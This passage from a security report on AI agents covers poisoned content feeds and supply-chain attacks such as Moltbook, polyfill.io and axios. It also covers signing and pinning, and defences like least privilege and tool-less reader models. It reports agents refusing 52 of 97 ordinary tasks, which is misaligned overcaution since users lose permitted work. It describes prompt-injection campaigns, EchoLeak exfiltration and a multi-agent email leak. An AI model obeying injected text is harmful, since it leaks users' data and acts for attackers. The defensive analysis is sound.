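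On 2 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the exposed data. This is only mildly reassuring, because the report came just a day after the repair. 404 Media reported that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw, so an attacker could have found it too. Wiz thought the exposure cast doubt on all posts and votes from that period.

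The figure of 1.5 million can also overstate the risk. A token gave an attacker control of a Moltbook account, but not of the owner's computer. To reach the computer, the attacker would have needed an agent to read a malicious post and act on it. Many of the accounts may never have belonged to a working agent, because anyone could register them in bulk with a simple program.

### How far a harmless link spread

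*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security research group Zenity Labs, gives a better idea of how many agents would respond. Zenity published posts that encouraged agents to open a link, and recorded each visitor's internet address. In under a week it logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States. Zenity counted each address as one agent, but an agent can change addresses and several agents can share one. In its conclusion, Zenity refers more cautiously to "hundreds" of agents.

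The main difficulty was getting anyone to see the posts. Cryptocurrency spam filled the busiest forum so fast that an ordinary post dropped off the list of the 15 newest in less than a minute. The list of popular posts hardly changed. Some stayed on it for over 17 days, and Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 votes within a minute to join them. Moltbook also limited how often each account could post and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. Zenity got around these rules by using several accounts and varying its wording, and it also voted for its own posts.

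The agents' judgement was another obstacle. In laboratory tests with GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, agents largely ignored simple injections and sometimes voted against posts that looked like spam, but they responded better to posts that resembled ordinary discussion. Opening a link is also a small request, and the campaign doesn't show how many agents would have handed over a password or run a command.

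Most of these obstacles would not affect a dishonest operator, who sets the ranking and the posting limits. An intruder with the access Wiz found could also have avoided them by rewriting a post that was already near the top. Zenity's count is therefore a poor guide to how many agents someone in control of the site could reach. The agents could still have refused to act on what they read.

Outsiders attacked Moltbook's agents through ordinary posts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 injection attacks in the site's first 72 hours, most of them from one actor.

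### The feed as a control channel

*Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, argues that Moltbook's feed worked as an "unauthenticated control plane". A control plane is the part of a system that tells the other parts what to do. Moltbook's agents checked in on a schedule, often with nobody watching, and took in text without proof of who had written it. Irregular compares the result to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that take orders from one place, except that Moltbook's users had connected their machines voluntarily.

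Irregular also points out that an OpenClaw agent can edit its own list of recurring tasks. If the agent copied a malicious post into that list, the software would treat the post as an instruction from the owner, and it would stay there even if the feed were repaired or closed.

The botnet comparison fits the operator's instruction file better than it fits the posts. A program in a botnet carries out any command it receives, while agents ignored many of Zenity's test posts. But an agent that had joined Moltbook in the usual way had a standing order to follow the file. Irregular did not measure how reliably agents followed it and based its argument on the design.

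It also warned that a maintainer could turn against the users, or lose control of the channel to someone who would. Soon afterwards, on 10 March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to buy Moltbook. Even if the sale was harmless, an agent that still had the recurring task would go on taking instructions from whoever ran that address, though the agent's owner had never chosen them.

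### How polyfill.io changed hands

The same thing had already happened to the software service polyfill.io, with a much less reputable buyer. A polyfill is code that adds a missing feature to an older browser. A Financial Times team built polyfill.io in 2014, and it supplied polyfills to other people's websites. A site added one line to its pages, and each visitor's browser then fetched a script that polyfill.io had put together for that browser. Willison (2024) explained in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* that so many sites relied on one hosted service because it tailored scripts in this way.

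cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. In February 2024 a Chinese-operated company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub repository. Andrew Betts, who had created the service, publicly urged websites to remove it that same month. Two companies that deliver web content, Fastly and Cloudflare, put up safe copies. Hundreds of thousands of sites nevertheless kept the original line.

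By June the script was redirecting some visitors to betting sites. According to Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024), it did so only on certain mobile devices at certain hours, and not when it detected a site's administrator. A site owner who checked the page from an office computer would have seen nothing unusual. Complaints on the project's GitHub page quickly disappeared.

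Early reports of 100,000 affected sites were too low. cside says that number was the default limit on results in the researchers' search tool, and its own search found more than 490,000. cside's business is monitoring such scripts, so it has a reason to stress the scale. However, TechRadar's *Polyfill code breach much bigger than previously thought* reported that the internet-scanning company Censys also counted 384,773 about a week after the attack became public. These are counts of sites that linked to the service, so they don't show how many visitors it redirected.

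Other companies ended the attack. Cloudflare replaced polyfill.io links in its customers' pages with links to its own copy of the script as it delivered the pages, and the domain's registrar suspended polyfill.io on 27 June 2024. In May 2026, 61,593 pages still linked to polyfill.io. By then, the U.S. government had sanctioned Funnull. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* accuses the company of buying a repository of developers' code and altering it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites, but does not name polyfill.io.

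### The hijacked axios package

Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests, and developers download it about 100 million times a week. Attackers spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of what happened. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The supposed update gave the attackers remote control of the machine, including access to the maintainer's npm account.

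On 31 March 2026, the attackers used that account to publish two malicious versions, the first at 00:21 UTC and the second at about 01:00. Users noticed almost at once and reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used the maintainer's own account to delete the reports. Another contributor drew attention to the deletions and contacted npm. The malicious versions were gone by 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributed the attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

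At the usual rate, developers and their automated systems would have downloaded axios about 1.7 million times in those three hours. Many of those downloads would not have included the malicious code, because a project that pins an older version keeps getting that version. But the first infection that the security company Huntress saw came just 89 seconds after the release, according to United Nations University. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that at least 135 of the computers the company observed contacted the attackers' servers. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* estimates that about 80% of cloud and code environments contain axios, and that the malicious version ran in 3% of affected environments.

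The attack was one of several that spring. Larsen and colleagues report that another group had recently tampered with software associated with the security tools Trivy and Checkmarx and with LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

### Why a live feed is closer to polyfill.io

In both cases the customers had chosen the right supplier, and the people running the project's page could delete warnings. The important difference is what the customers received.

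| | axios | polyfill.io | A live search feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives | A numbered version | A script made for each browser | Passages chosen for each query |
| Do all customers get the same thing? | Yes, if they install the same version | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| When does a change take effect? | At the next installation or update | When a browser next fetches the script | At the next query |
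| Can a customer stay with an older copy? | Yes, by pinning | Only by hosting a copy | Only by saving the text |

Everyone who installed the bad version of axios got the same file, so one person who found the malicious code could warn all the others, and investigators could study it afterwards. With polyfill.io, researchers could study only the responses that someone had happened to capture. The code they recovered only redirected visitors. cside notes that a version aimed at a single valuable target might never have appeared in a public scan, so nobody can be certain that the attack did nothing else.

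A search feed would be at least as hard to investigate. Its answers change for legitimate reasons, such as new pages or a different ranking, so a customer who gets an unfamiliar passage has little reason to be suspicious. There is usually no version number to report and no public copy of what one agent received at a given time. A fixed fingerprint of an approved file would expose any change, but cside points out, in discussing polyfill.io, that such fingerprints are hard to maintain when a service's legitimate output keeps varying.

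Some feeds, like the axios package, can be used from a saved copy. For example, a company can save a library's manual, review it and let its agents read only that copy. Agents could have used Moltbook's instruction file this way too, but they were instructed to fetch it again each time.

Live delivery makes repairs faster. The registrar cut off every site that used polyfill.io by suspending one domain, whereas removing the bad versions of axios from npm didn't fix computers that had already installed them. Stored copies along the way reduce this advantage. cside mentions a 2023 attack on Ledger's Connect Kit, a library for cryptocurrency applications, in which stored copies kept the malicious code in circulation after Ledger had published a fix. If an agent has already run a harmful command or changed its own task list, correcting the feed won't undo the damage.

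### Steering customers toward a product

An operator could also abuse its position without spreading malware, by steering agents toward a product. Tran notes that Microsoft researchers have documented companies trying to make AI assistants persistently recommend them, which Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The news publisher that showed a bank's sponsored text only to agents did something related on its own pages. Both examples show that companies have a commercial interest in what agents read, though neither involves a search service selling places in its results.

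In the October 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller's product text steered the customer's agent, which gives some idea of how well this could work. The paper calls the seller a "provider", but the seller doesn't operate a feed and knows nothing about the customer. The text tells the agent to concentrate on the product, relate it to whatever the agent knows about the customer, and offer help with the next steps. Because the agent works out the personal sales pitch, the same text can produce a different pitch for every customer without the seller needing to see anyone's private information.

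The researchers used 24 kinds of task, from shopping and travel to choosing software, each with two customer profiles and three levels of difficulty. The agent chose from three products. GPT-5 was the agent, and six models, including GPT-5, played the customer. In the test environment with the largest effect, the average share of customers who accepted the seller's product rose from 9.5% to 86.9%.

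In the hardest cases, the seller's product was worse and more expensive than its rivals. No simulated customer accepted it without the added directions, but between 12.5% and 89.6% did with them, depending on the environment and the model playing the customer.

When GPT-5 played both parts in that environment, directions that only promoted the product led to acceptance in 43.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to relate the product to the customer raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. But when the researchers replayed 43 of the proposals with details that did not fit the customer's requirements, the customer rejected every one.

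The team also tried longer conversations, in which the customer could object to a request, such as one to join an event or take on unpaid work. Full agreement rose from 8% to 24%, but there were only 25 tasks, so the increase was from two to six.

Apart from the simulated customers, the study's main limit is that every product met the customer's basic requirements, so the results apply to choices among plausible options. The researchers also didn't try to get past any defences. They studied what happens once an agent takes in such text, so the results don't show how often the text would reach an agent in a real product.

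A dishonest feed operator could rewrite the facts about rival products or leave the rivals out, which this seller could not do. Wang and colleagues did not test such tampering, and the agent in their experiment always had accurate facts about the rivals. A customer would have trouble noticing the tampering, because the agent would recommend a real product that did roughly what the customer had asked for.

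## Which provenance and signing practices carry over from software packages

Software developers already have several ways to detect whether a file was altered in transit from the supplier. Most of these checks are designed for a fixed file that every customer receives, so they suit a software library's manual much better than search results.

### Hashes, lockfiles and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 letters and digits whatever the size of the file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. A matching hash shows that a file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier, but not who made the file or whether anyone had read it.

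A lockfile lists the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package a project uses. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match. But the lockfile records whatever the developer installed first, so if that was a stranger's package, later installs will use it too.

A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that file. The main limit for content feeds is that it does not show that the contents are true or safe to follow. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same limit in software with a signed MCP tool that did its advertised job while leaking confidential data. A signed manual that gives a false package name would also pass the signature check.

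Ordinary signing is also hard in practice because users have to find out who owns a key and publishers have to keep their private keys safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The developer's software creates a new key pair and proves the developer's identity by logging in to an account, such as an email account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate linking that identity to the public key. The software signs the file, discards the private key, and records the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log that nobody can edit without detection.

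A user's software then checks that the signature matches the file, that the identity is the expected one, that the certificate came from Sigstore, and that the log contains the entry. The log can't stop a thief who takes over a developer's account, but it makes the theft visible to anyone who checks it. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University checks that nobody has removed or changed old entries. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves it to users to watch for certificates that someone else obtained in their name.

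A public log could help expose a feed operator who sends altered text to a single customer. If agents accepted only logged documents, the operator would have to leave evidence of the altered version in the log, where others could find it. This would work for manuals, which have few versions, but poorly for search, where nearly every answer is different and an unfamiliar entry wouldn't suggest tampering.

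### Build attestations and the TanStack attack

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security standards for building software. It defines an attestation that lists the hash of the finished package, the hashes of the source code and other inputs, the build process, and the service that ran it. The attestation uses a format from in-toto, a project for recording the steps in making software. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing the inputs, so an attestation can omit something that affected the result.

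Attestations work well against dependency confusion because an attacker can't produce one that traces a package to the company's own source code. But the installer must check for that specific source, since an attacker can attach a valid attestation that names a different source.

In May 2026, attackers got past this protection at TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. They ran their code inside TanStack's genuine release process, stole the temporary credential it used for publishing, and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages. Every file had a valid attestation naming the correct source code and release process. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity explained that an attestation shows which process produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

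StepSecurity also said the attestations met SLSA level 3. SLSA (2026) disagreed, because npm's built-in attestations reach only level 2. Level 3 requires the build service to stop builds from interfering with each other or reaching the signing keys. SLSA was defending its own standard, but the attack did depend on things that level 3 prohibits. A simpler warning sign, according to SLSA, was that both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure.

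A provider's converter could fail in the same way. If an intruder controlled it, the provider's attestation would correctly identify the converter and the original page, but the attested text would include the intruder's changes.

### How expiry dates stop the replay of old content

A signature stays valid after the content goes out of date. An attacker can exploit this by sending customers an old, correctly signed file with a known mistake in it. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, prevents this with signed version numbers and expiry dates.

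The framework uses several keys with separate roles. The root key determines which other keys are trusted. The targets key signs a list of approved files and their hashes, and the snapshot key signs the current version number of that list. At short intervals, an automated process uses the timestamp key to sign a statement identifying the latest snapshot. A project can also require several people's signatures for important steps, so that one stolen key is not enough to authorize them.

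Suppose a publisher signs a new timestamp statement at 9:00 every morning, valid for 24 hours. At noon on 3 March, it replaces version 7 of a manual, which names the wrong package, with version 8. An attacker who controls a download server keeps offering version 7. An agent's software that has already seen version 8 rejects it because the version number is lower. Software that has never seen version 8 accepts version 7 until the statement expires at 9:00 on 4 March, then reports a problem because the attacker can't sign a new statement. The expiry limits the attack to 21 hours; without it, the attacker could keep serving version 7 to that software indefinitely.

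The expiry date therefore limits replay but doesn't prevent it. The in-toto project acknowledges this weakness in its signed files in an advisory, which includes a reviewer's recommendation to add a version number. A shorter validity period leaves less time for replay but requires more frequent signing, which in practice means keeping a key on a computer connected to the internet. The Update Framework allows this for the timestamp key, because a thief couldn't use it to approve a new file, but requires the keys that approve files to be kept offline.

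A search provider can't keep its approval key offline, because it has to sign each answer as it produces it. An intruder who takes over the service could probably sign altered answers as easily as the provider signs genuine ones. A documentation service could keep its key offline, because its text changes only when somebody updates an entry.

### Signing on the web

Subresource Integrity is the counterpart to the lockfile for websites. When a page loads a script from another company, the page can include the script's expected hash, and the browser blocks the script if it doesn't match. Web Almanac's *Security*, part of an annual survey, found these hashes on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in 2025, each up by about 2.5 percentage points in a year. A page counts even if it protects only one of its scripts. The method doesn't suit scripts that legitimately vary, as polyfill.io's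 did.

In August 2025, Chrome's developers announced a feature to address this gap, planned for Chrome 141 (Chromestatus, 2025, *Intent to Ship*). It lets a page require a script to be signed with a particular key instead of matching a particular hash, so the supplier can change the script without breaking every page that uses it. Apple's browser project supported the idea, and Firefox's had not given a position. The feature protects scripts in a browser, so an agent's harness would need its own check for the text it fetches.

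The feature uses the same headers as HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing chosen parts of a web request or response. If publishers signed their pages this way, a provider could keep the signature and use it to show a customer that the original page came from the publisher's server. The provider can't show this with an encrypted connection alone.

The main system for images and other media is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as a signed record inside the file that identifies the AI model used, the inputs and later edits. OpenAI put these records in images from DALL·E 3. EU and California laws require machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, which gives companies a reason to adopt C2PA. A record of successive edits is close to what content feeds need, but a converter that keeps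 only a page's text would discard it unless the provider carried it separately.

### Proposals for llms.txt files and MCP

The files that websites publish for agents have almost none of these protections. On 11 June 2026, webhosting.today checked 736 companies in the hosting industry. Of the 589 that gave a clear answer, 110 had an llms.txt file, and none of those files had a signature or a published hash. This is unsurprising because the llms.txt proposal provided for neither, and companies had no signing standard to adopt.

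The audit also suggests why signatures alone would not be enough. Plugins for improving search rankings had generated 28 of the files. If an attacker hijacked one of those plugins, a website that automatically signed the plugin's output would sign the attacker's text too. Nine files were larger than 150 kilobytes, and the largest was 727 kilobytes, so few people would read files that large closely before signing them.

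*Agentic Reasoning Protocol (ARP)* (Deforth, April 2026) proposes a signed file, separate from llms.txt, in which a website makes claims about itself to agents. The owner publishes a public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domains, and signs the file with the matching private key. An agent checks that the file names the domain it requested, that the signature matches the public key, and that the signature hasn't expired. Deforth recommends that signatures last 90 days, which would let an attacker replay an old file for up to three months.

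An attacker might also remove the signature and present an altered file as an unsigned one. To prevent this, a domain's owner can publish a DNS rule that agents should reject unsigned versions. With these checks, an intruder who can edit the website couldn't forge the file without access to the private key or the DNS records. Someone who bought an abandoned domain could still sign anything, because they would control its DNS records. Deforth acknowledges that a valid signature does not make the file's claims true.

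The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It expired on 20 October 2026. A second version of the llms.txt format came out in August, but *Changes* (2026), which lists the revisions, does not mention signing.

MCP has more proposals, most of them meant to stop a server from changing a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) addressed this problem. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) would have each server sign a record of its tool's description, version and dependencies, and would store these records in a log. SchemaPin (2026), available as early test software in May, stores the first key it sees for a tool and rejects other keys later. This protects a user only if the first contact was with the genuine server.

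Signing a tool's description doesn't authenticate the text that the tool returns. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, would cover both by signing every message with a timestamp and a single-use number, so that an attacker can't resend it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* also specifies signed messages, but with a secret that both ends share. Either end could have produced the signature, so a customer couldn't use it to prove to an outsider what a provider had sent. In both designs, the signature covers what the server sent, so it doesn't show whether that text matches the original page.

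### When the provider changes a signed page

Suppose a publisher signs a page, and a provider then removes the menus and cuts the text into passages before delivering it. The publisher's signature is valid for the original page but not for the delivered text, and it would fail even if the provider had removed only a blank line. The check fails in the same way whether the provider tidied the layout or replaced the name of a package.

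The customer could fetch x and repeat the conversion, but that is the work it pays the provider to do. Two other remedies are more practical, and they require the customer to trust different parties.

A provider could sign the converted text together with a hash of the original page, the page's address, the time of the visit and the version of the conversion software. SLSA's attestation format already has fields for nearly all of this, with the text as the product, the page as the input, the conversion as the process and the provider as the builder. The signature would show that no reseller or MCP server had changed the text after it left the provider. The customer would still have to trust the provider to have fetched the real page and converted it honestly.

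An auditor could check some of this if the provider kept a copy of x. A publisher's signature would confirm where x came from, and the auditor could run the same version of f to see whether it produced y. Independent groups check software packages in a similar way, by rebuilding them from source code and comparing the results. This check would not work well for summaries, because a language model can word the same summary differently each time. The record would be useful even if the provider were dishonest, because a customer could show investigators what the provider had signed.

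The other remedy is for the publisher to produce and sign a version for agents, which the provider passes on unchanged. If anyone between the publisher and the customer changed a package name, the signature check would fail. The second version of llms.txt helps with delivery, since it gives websites a standard way to link each page to a Markdown copy.

Providers usually deliver passages instead of whole files, but a publisher can sign a file in a way that lets customers verify each passage separately. It hashes each passage, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. For a manual with 1,000 passages, the provider would send each passage with the signature and ten extra hashes, which total 320 bytes. The customer could then verify that passage without the rest of the manual, but wouldn't know if the next passage contained a warning.

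| What the customer wants to know | If the provider signs y | If the publisher signs a version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the publisher write this? | Trust the provider, unless the publisher also signed x | Check the publisher's signature |
| Did the conversion change the meaning? | Trust the provider, or an auditor who repeats the conversion | Trust the publisher, who made the conversion |
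| Is it current? | Trust the provider's record of when it fetched the page | Check the publisher's expiry date and version number |
| Did the provider leave out a better source? | Trust the provider | Trust the provider |
| Is it safe to follow? | The signature can't show this | The signature can't show this |

The publisher's signature is the better choice for software manuals, because a fairly small number of projects write the manuals that coding agents use most, and those projects have a strong interest in getting the package names right. Independent programmers whose tutorials appear in the same search results may never sign anything. A publisher who automatically signs pages with comments would also sign text by strangers, and one who writes a separate version for agents could tell them something different from what people see. For most of the web, the provider's own record is therefore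 the only realistic option.

### Pinning and the need for fresh text

Pinning means accepting only one exact, reviewed version of a file. It suits documentation because a project that uses version 4 of a payment library needs the manual for version 4, even after version 5 comes out. A company can record the hash of a reviewed copy to keep its agents on that copy until it upgrades the library. Someone still has to watch for later corrections and security warnings, which the pinned copy will not contain.

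Pinning a hash works poorly for news and search services, because their customers pay for text that may not have existed the day before. A news feed pinned one day is of little use the next, and a search service can't supply the hash of an answer it hasn't yet assembled. Customers can instead pin the publisher's key, as Chrome's feature does for scripts. This stops others from impersonating the publisher, but it gives up the main benefit of pinning the text itself, which is that somebody has read it before the agent does.

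A developer could let an agent search live pages for explanations but take package names and installation commands only from pinned manuals. The agent would still learn about new errors and recent changes, but an altered search result couldn't change what it installed.

Pinning a file does not protect what the file points to, such as AIR's linked page or an unowned package name.

### Waiting before accepting a new version

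Some installers can refuse versions younger than a set age, which gives others time to find a problem. The hijacked versions of axios were available for less than three hours, and devtake reports that an outside researcher identified the malicious TanStack packages about 20 minutes after they appeared. A one-day wait would have avoided both. It would not have helped with polyfill.io, where the redirects began to attract attention months after the new owner took over.

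Delaying installation works for packages because security companies examine new releases without waiting for customers to install them. Fewer of them examine text written for agents. WordPress, the software behind about 40% of websites, delays automatic plugin updates by 24 hours by default, but webhosting.today points out that the delay covers only the plugin's code. Once a hijacked plugin has passed the delay, it can publish text in llms.txt files immediately.

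A documentation provider could use a waiting period to compare the old and new versions of each entry. Most edits don't add a package, a domain or an installation command, so a person could review the few that do. A search provider would have much more text to compare and would lose some of the freshness it sells.

A waiting period also delays repairs. If a publisher removes a malicious line, a one-day wait keeps it in use for another day. A provider could exempt deletions, but an attacker can also do harm by deleting a warning. It would be safer to let the publisher withdraw an entire entry immediately and delay only the replacement.

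### Recalling bad content

When a package turns out to be malicious, the registry can remove it, and companies can search their lockfiles to see whether they installed it. A content provider can also delete its stored copies, but finding out who has already received the text is harder.

When the provider delivers text, it knows what it sent and which account requested it. If it records the account, the time and the hash of each passage, it can later identify the affected accounts. One company may run thousands of agents through a single account, so the provider can't identify individual agents unless the customer labels their requests. If the account belongs to a reseller, the reseller has to search its own records.

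Some operators don't have user accounts to search. Sharif cites a survey of 518 MCP servers in active use, 41% of which required no authentication. The operators of those servers might have users' network addresses but often couldn't contact the users. A company that publishes an llms.txt file is in the same position.

Customers could keep the records themselves, which would suit those who don't want a provider to keep a history of their queries. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that creates a signed receipt for every tool call, with the tool's name, the request, the time and a hash of the output. A provider could then publish the hashes of the bad passages, and customers could search their own receipts without revealing what their agents had read.

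A hash finds only exact copies, however, and the provider may have cut one page into many different passages. The provider would need a record linking the original page to every version it had delivered, and signing each y together with the hash of x would create one. The receipts also have to identify what the agent read. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, records the tool, the decision and the time, but omits the contents of the request for privacy. Such receipts could show that an agent had run a search during the affected period, but not which passage it had read.

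Identifying every recipient would not undo what their agents did. In the Context Hub experiment, the false instruction remained in the project's own files. According to the LAP Blog post, a malicious package could also change Context Hub's settings on the user's computer, and clearing the stored documents would not reverse the change. Shmueli did not test this, but it shows why a recall notice has to tell customers which files and settings to inspect, as well as which text to delete.

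### Five cases against four practices

The verdicts below come from analysis of the published accounts of each case, not from tests. "Partly" means the practice would have stopped one form of the attack or limited the damage.

| Case | Signing | Pinning | Ownership checks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context7's Custom Rules | No. The attacker wrote the rules and could have signed them. | Partly. It blocks rules added after a review, but not rules that the reviewer missed. | Partly. They expose a copy of someone else's library, but an attacker can own a real one. | Partly. Upstash could clean the rules for everyone, but not recover stolen passwords. |
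| Context Hub's false guides | No. The project's signature would cover any guide that a maintainer accepted. | Partly. It blocks later changes, but not a guide that was false from the start. | Yes. The contributor couldn't prove control of Stripe's or Plaid's domain. | Partly. Maintainers could delete a guide, but not the lines that agents had copied into projects. |
| Unowned names | No. The company would have signed its own mistake. | No. The manual stays the same while the name gets a new owner. | Yes. They reveal that the name has no owner or the wrong one. | Partly. A registry can remove the package, but some computers will already have run it. |
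| AIR's changed link | No. AIR could have signed both the skill and the page. | Partly. It works only if the pinned copy includes the linked page. | Yes. The domain belonged to AIR and not to Google. | Partly. The collection could withdraw the skill, but not undo what a script had done. |
| Moltbook's open database | Partly. Keys kept on the agents' computers would expose a rewritten post, but not an attacker's own post. | Partly. It suits the instruction file, but not a stream of new posts. | No. The site and the database belonged to the real operator. | Partly. The operator could restore the posts, but not the task lists that agents had changed. |

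Signing works poorly here because the text usually came from someone entitled to publish it, such as a library's owner or a company that had made a mistake. Ownership checks work better because in three of the cases, the name, domain or guide did not belong to the company an agent would have associated with it.

However, if Context Hub accepted guides only from people who could prove control of the vendor's domain, it would exclude the volunteers who write about other companies' software. It could instead reserve the "official" label for vendors who provide that proof, as Shmueli recommended, and let customers decide whether their agents may read other guides.

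## Isolating the agent from what it reads

Some hostile text will get past signatures, pinning and ownership checks, so agent developers also need to limit what it can do once a model reads it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. They treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software has to check before anything runs.

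David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends having ordinary software enforce limits, whatever the model has read.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. In the payment library example, the agent has to read the shop's code, edit files in one folder and install a package. It doesn't need the keys that charge real cards, because it can test its work with keys that move no money. It doesn't need the developer's email either. If the developer withholds both, someone who takes control of the agent can misuse only the access it still has.

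An attacker can steal data through injected text only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used all three. A single email from an outsider caused Copilot to send out company data through images and links that the software fetched without anyone clicking on them.

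Blocking an agent from sending data out does not prevent other kinds of harm. The agent can still delete files or write a false package name into a project.

David C also relays a stricter rule, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A search feed can contain text from anyone, so under this rule an agent that had just searched the web could do almost nothing for the developer. According to The Record, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

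### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on examples in which a tool result contains an instruction, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This requires no change to the harness and adds little to the running cost. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that by mid-2025 fixed collections of attacks no longer worked on the leading models.

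People could still find new attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs a public competition in which participants try to make agents leak or destroy data, or spend money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an edition with 13 models from nine companies, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

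Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They created 100 tasks and counted an attack as successful if the model made a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. An automated attacker running on Gemini 4 Argon had up to 320 tries at each task. The table shows the share of tasks in which every try failed.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted 320 tries |
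|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When the attacker ran on one of the older Gemini models instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all of the attacks within 150 tries. A model's resistance therefore depends partly on which model the attacker uses, and a good result may not last once a stronger attacker model comes out.

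These figures may overstate the danger in ordinary use. The unwanted tool calls were mostly harmless, and a model might refuse harmful ones. Google had also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. But in a separate test with malicious goals and those defences on, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 tasks within 25 tries.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so attacks on some tasks seem to have failed however often the attacker tried.

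With a content feed, an attacker doesn't need to try the same agent repeatedly, because one text can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the text, a 4.7% success rate would mean 470 obeyed it. Agents that use the same model would probably respond alike, so the real number could be close to zero or much higher.

Training may also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks in a test that contained no injections. They suspected that the model recognised the tasks from a well-known security benchmark, in which case it would refuse less often in real use.

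Other defences that depend on a model recognising hostile text have also done badly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attackers who adapted to twelve published defences defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

### A separate reader without tools

Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees outside text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the planner decides to fetch the notes, have the reader summarise them and email the result to the colleague. The harness passes the summary along without showing it to the planner. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a second recipient.

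This protection fails if a model with tools later reads the summary. Page summaries from a search provider such as Exa therefore don't isolate a customer's agent. Even if the provider's summarising model has no tools, the customer's agent does, and it reads the summaries.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in teams of agents. In one test, three agents running on GPT-5.2 each had this kind of separation, and the user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything it received as a trusted request. As a result, text planted in the database led the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

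### Fixing the plan before reading

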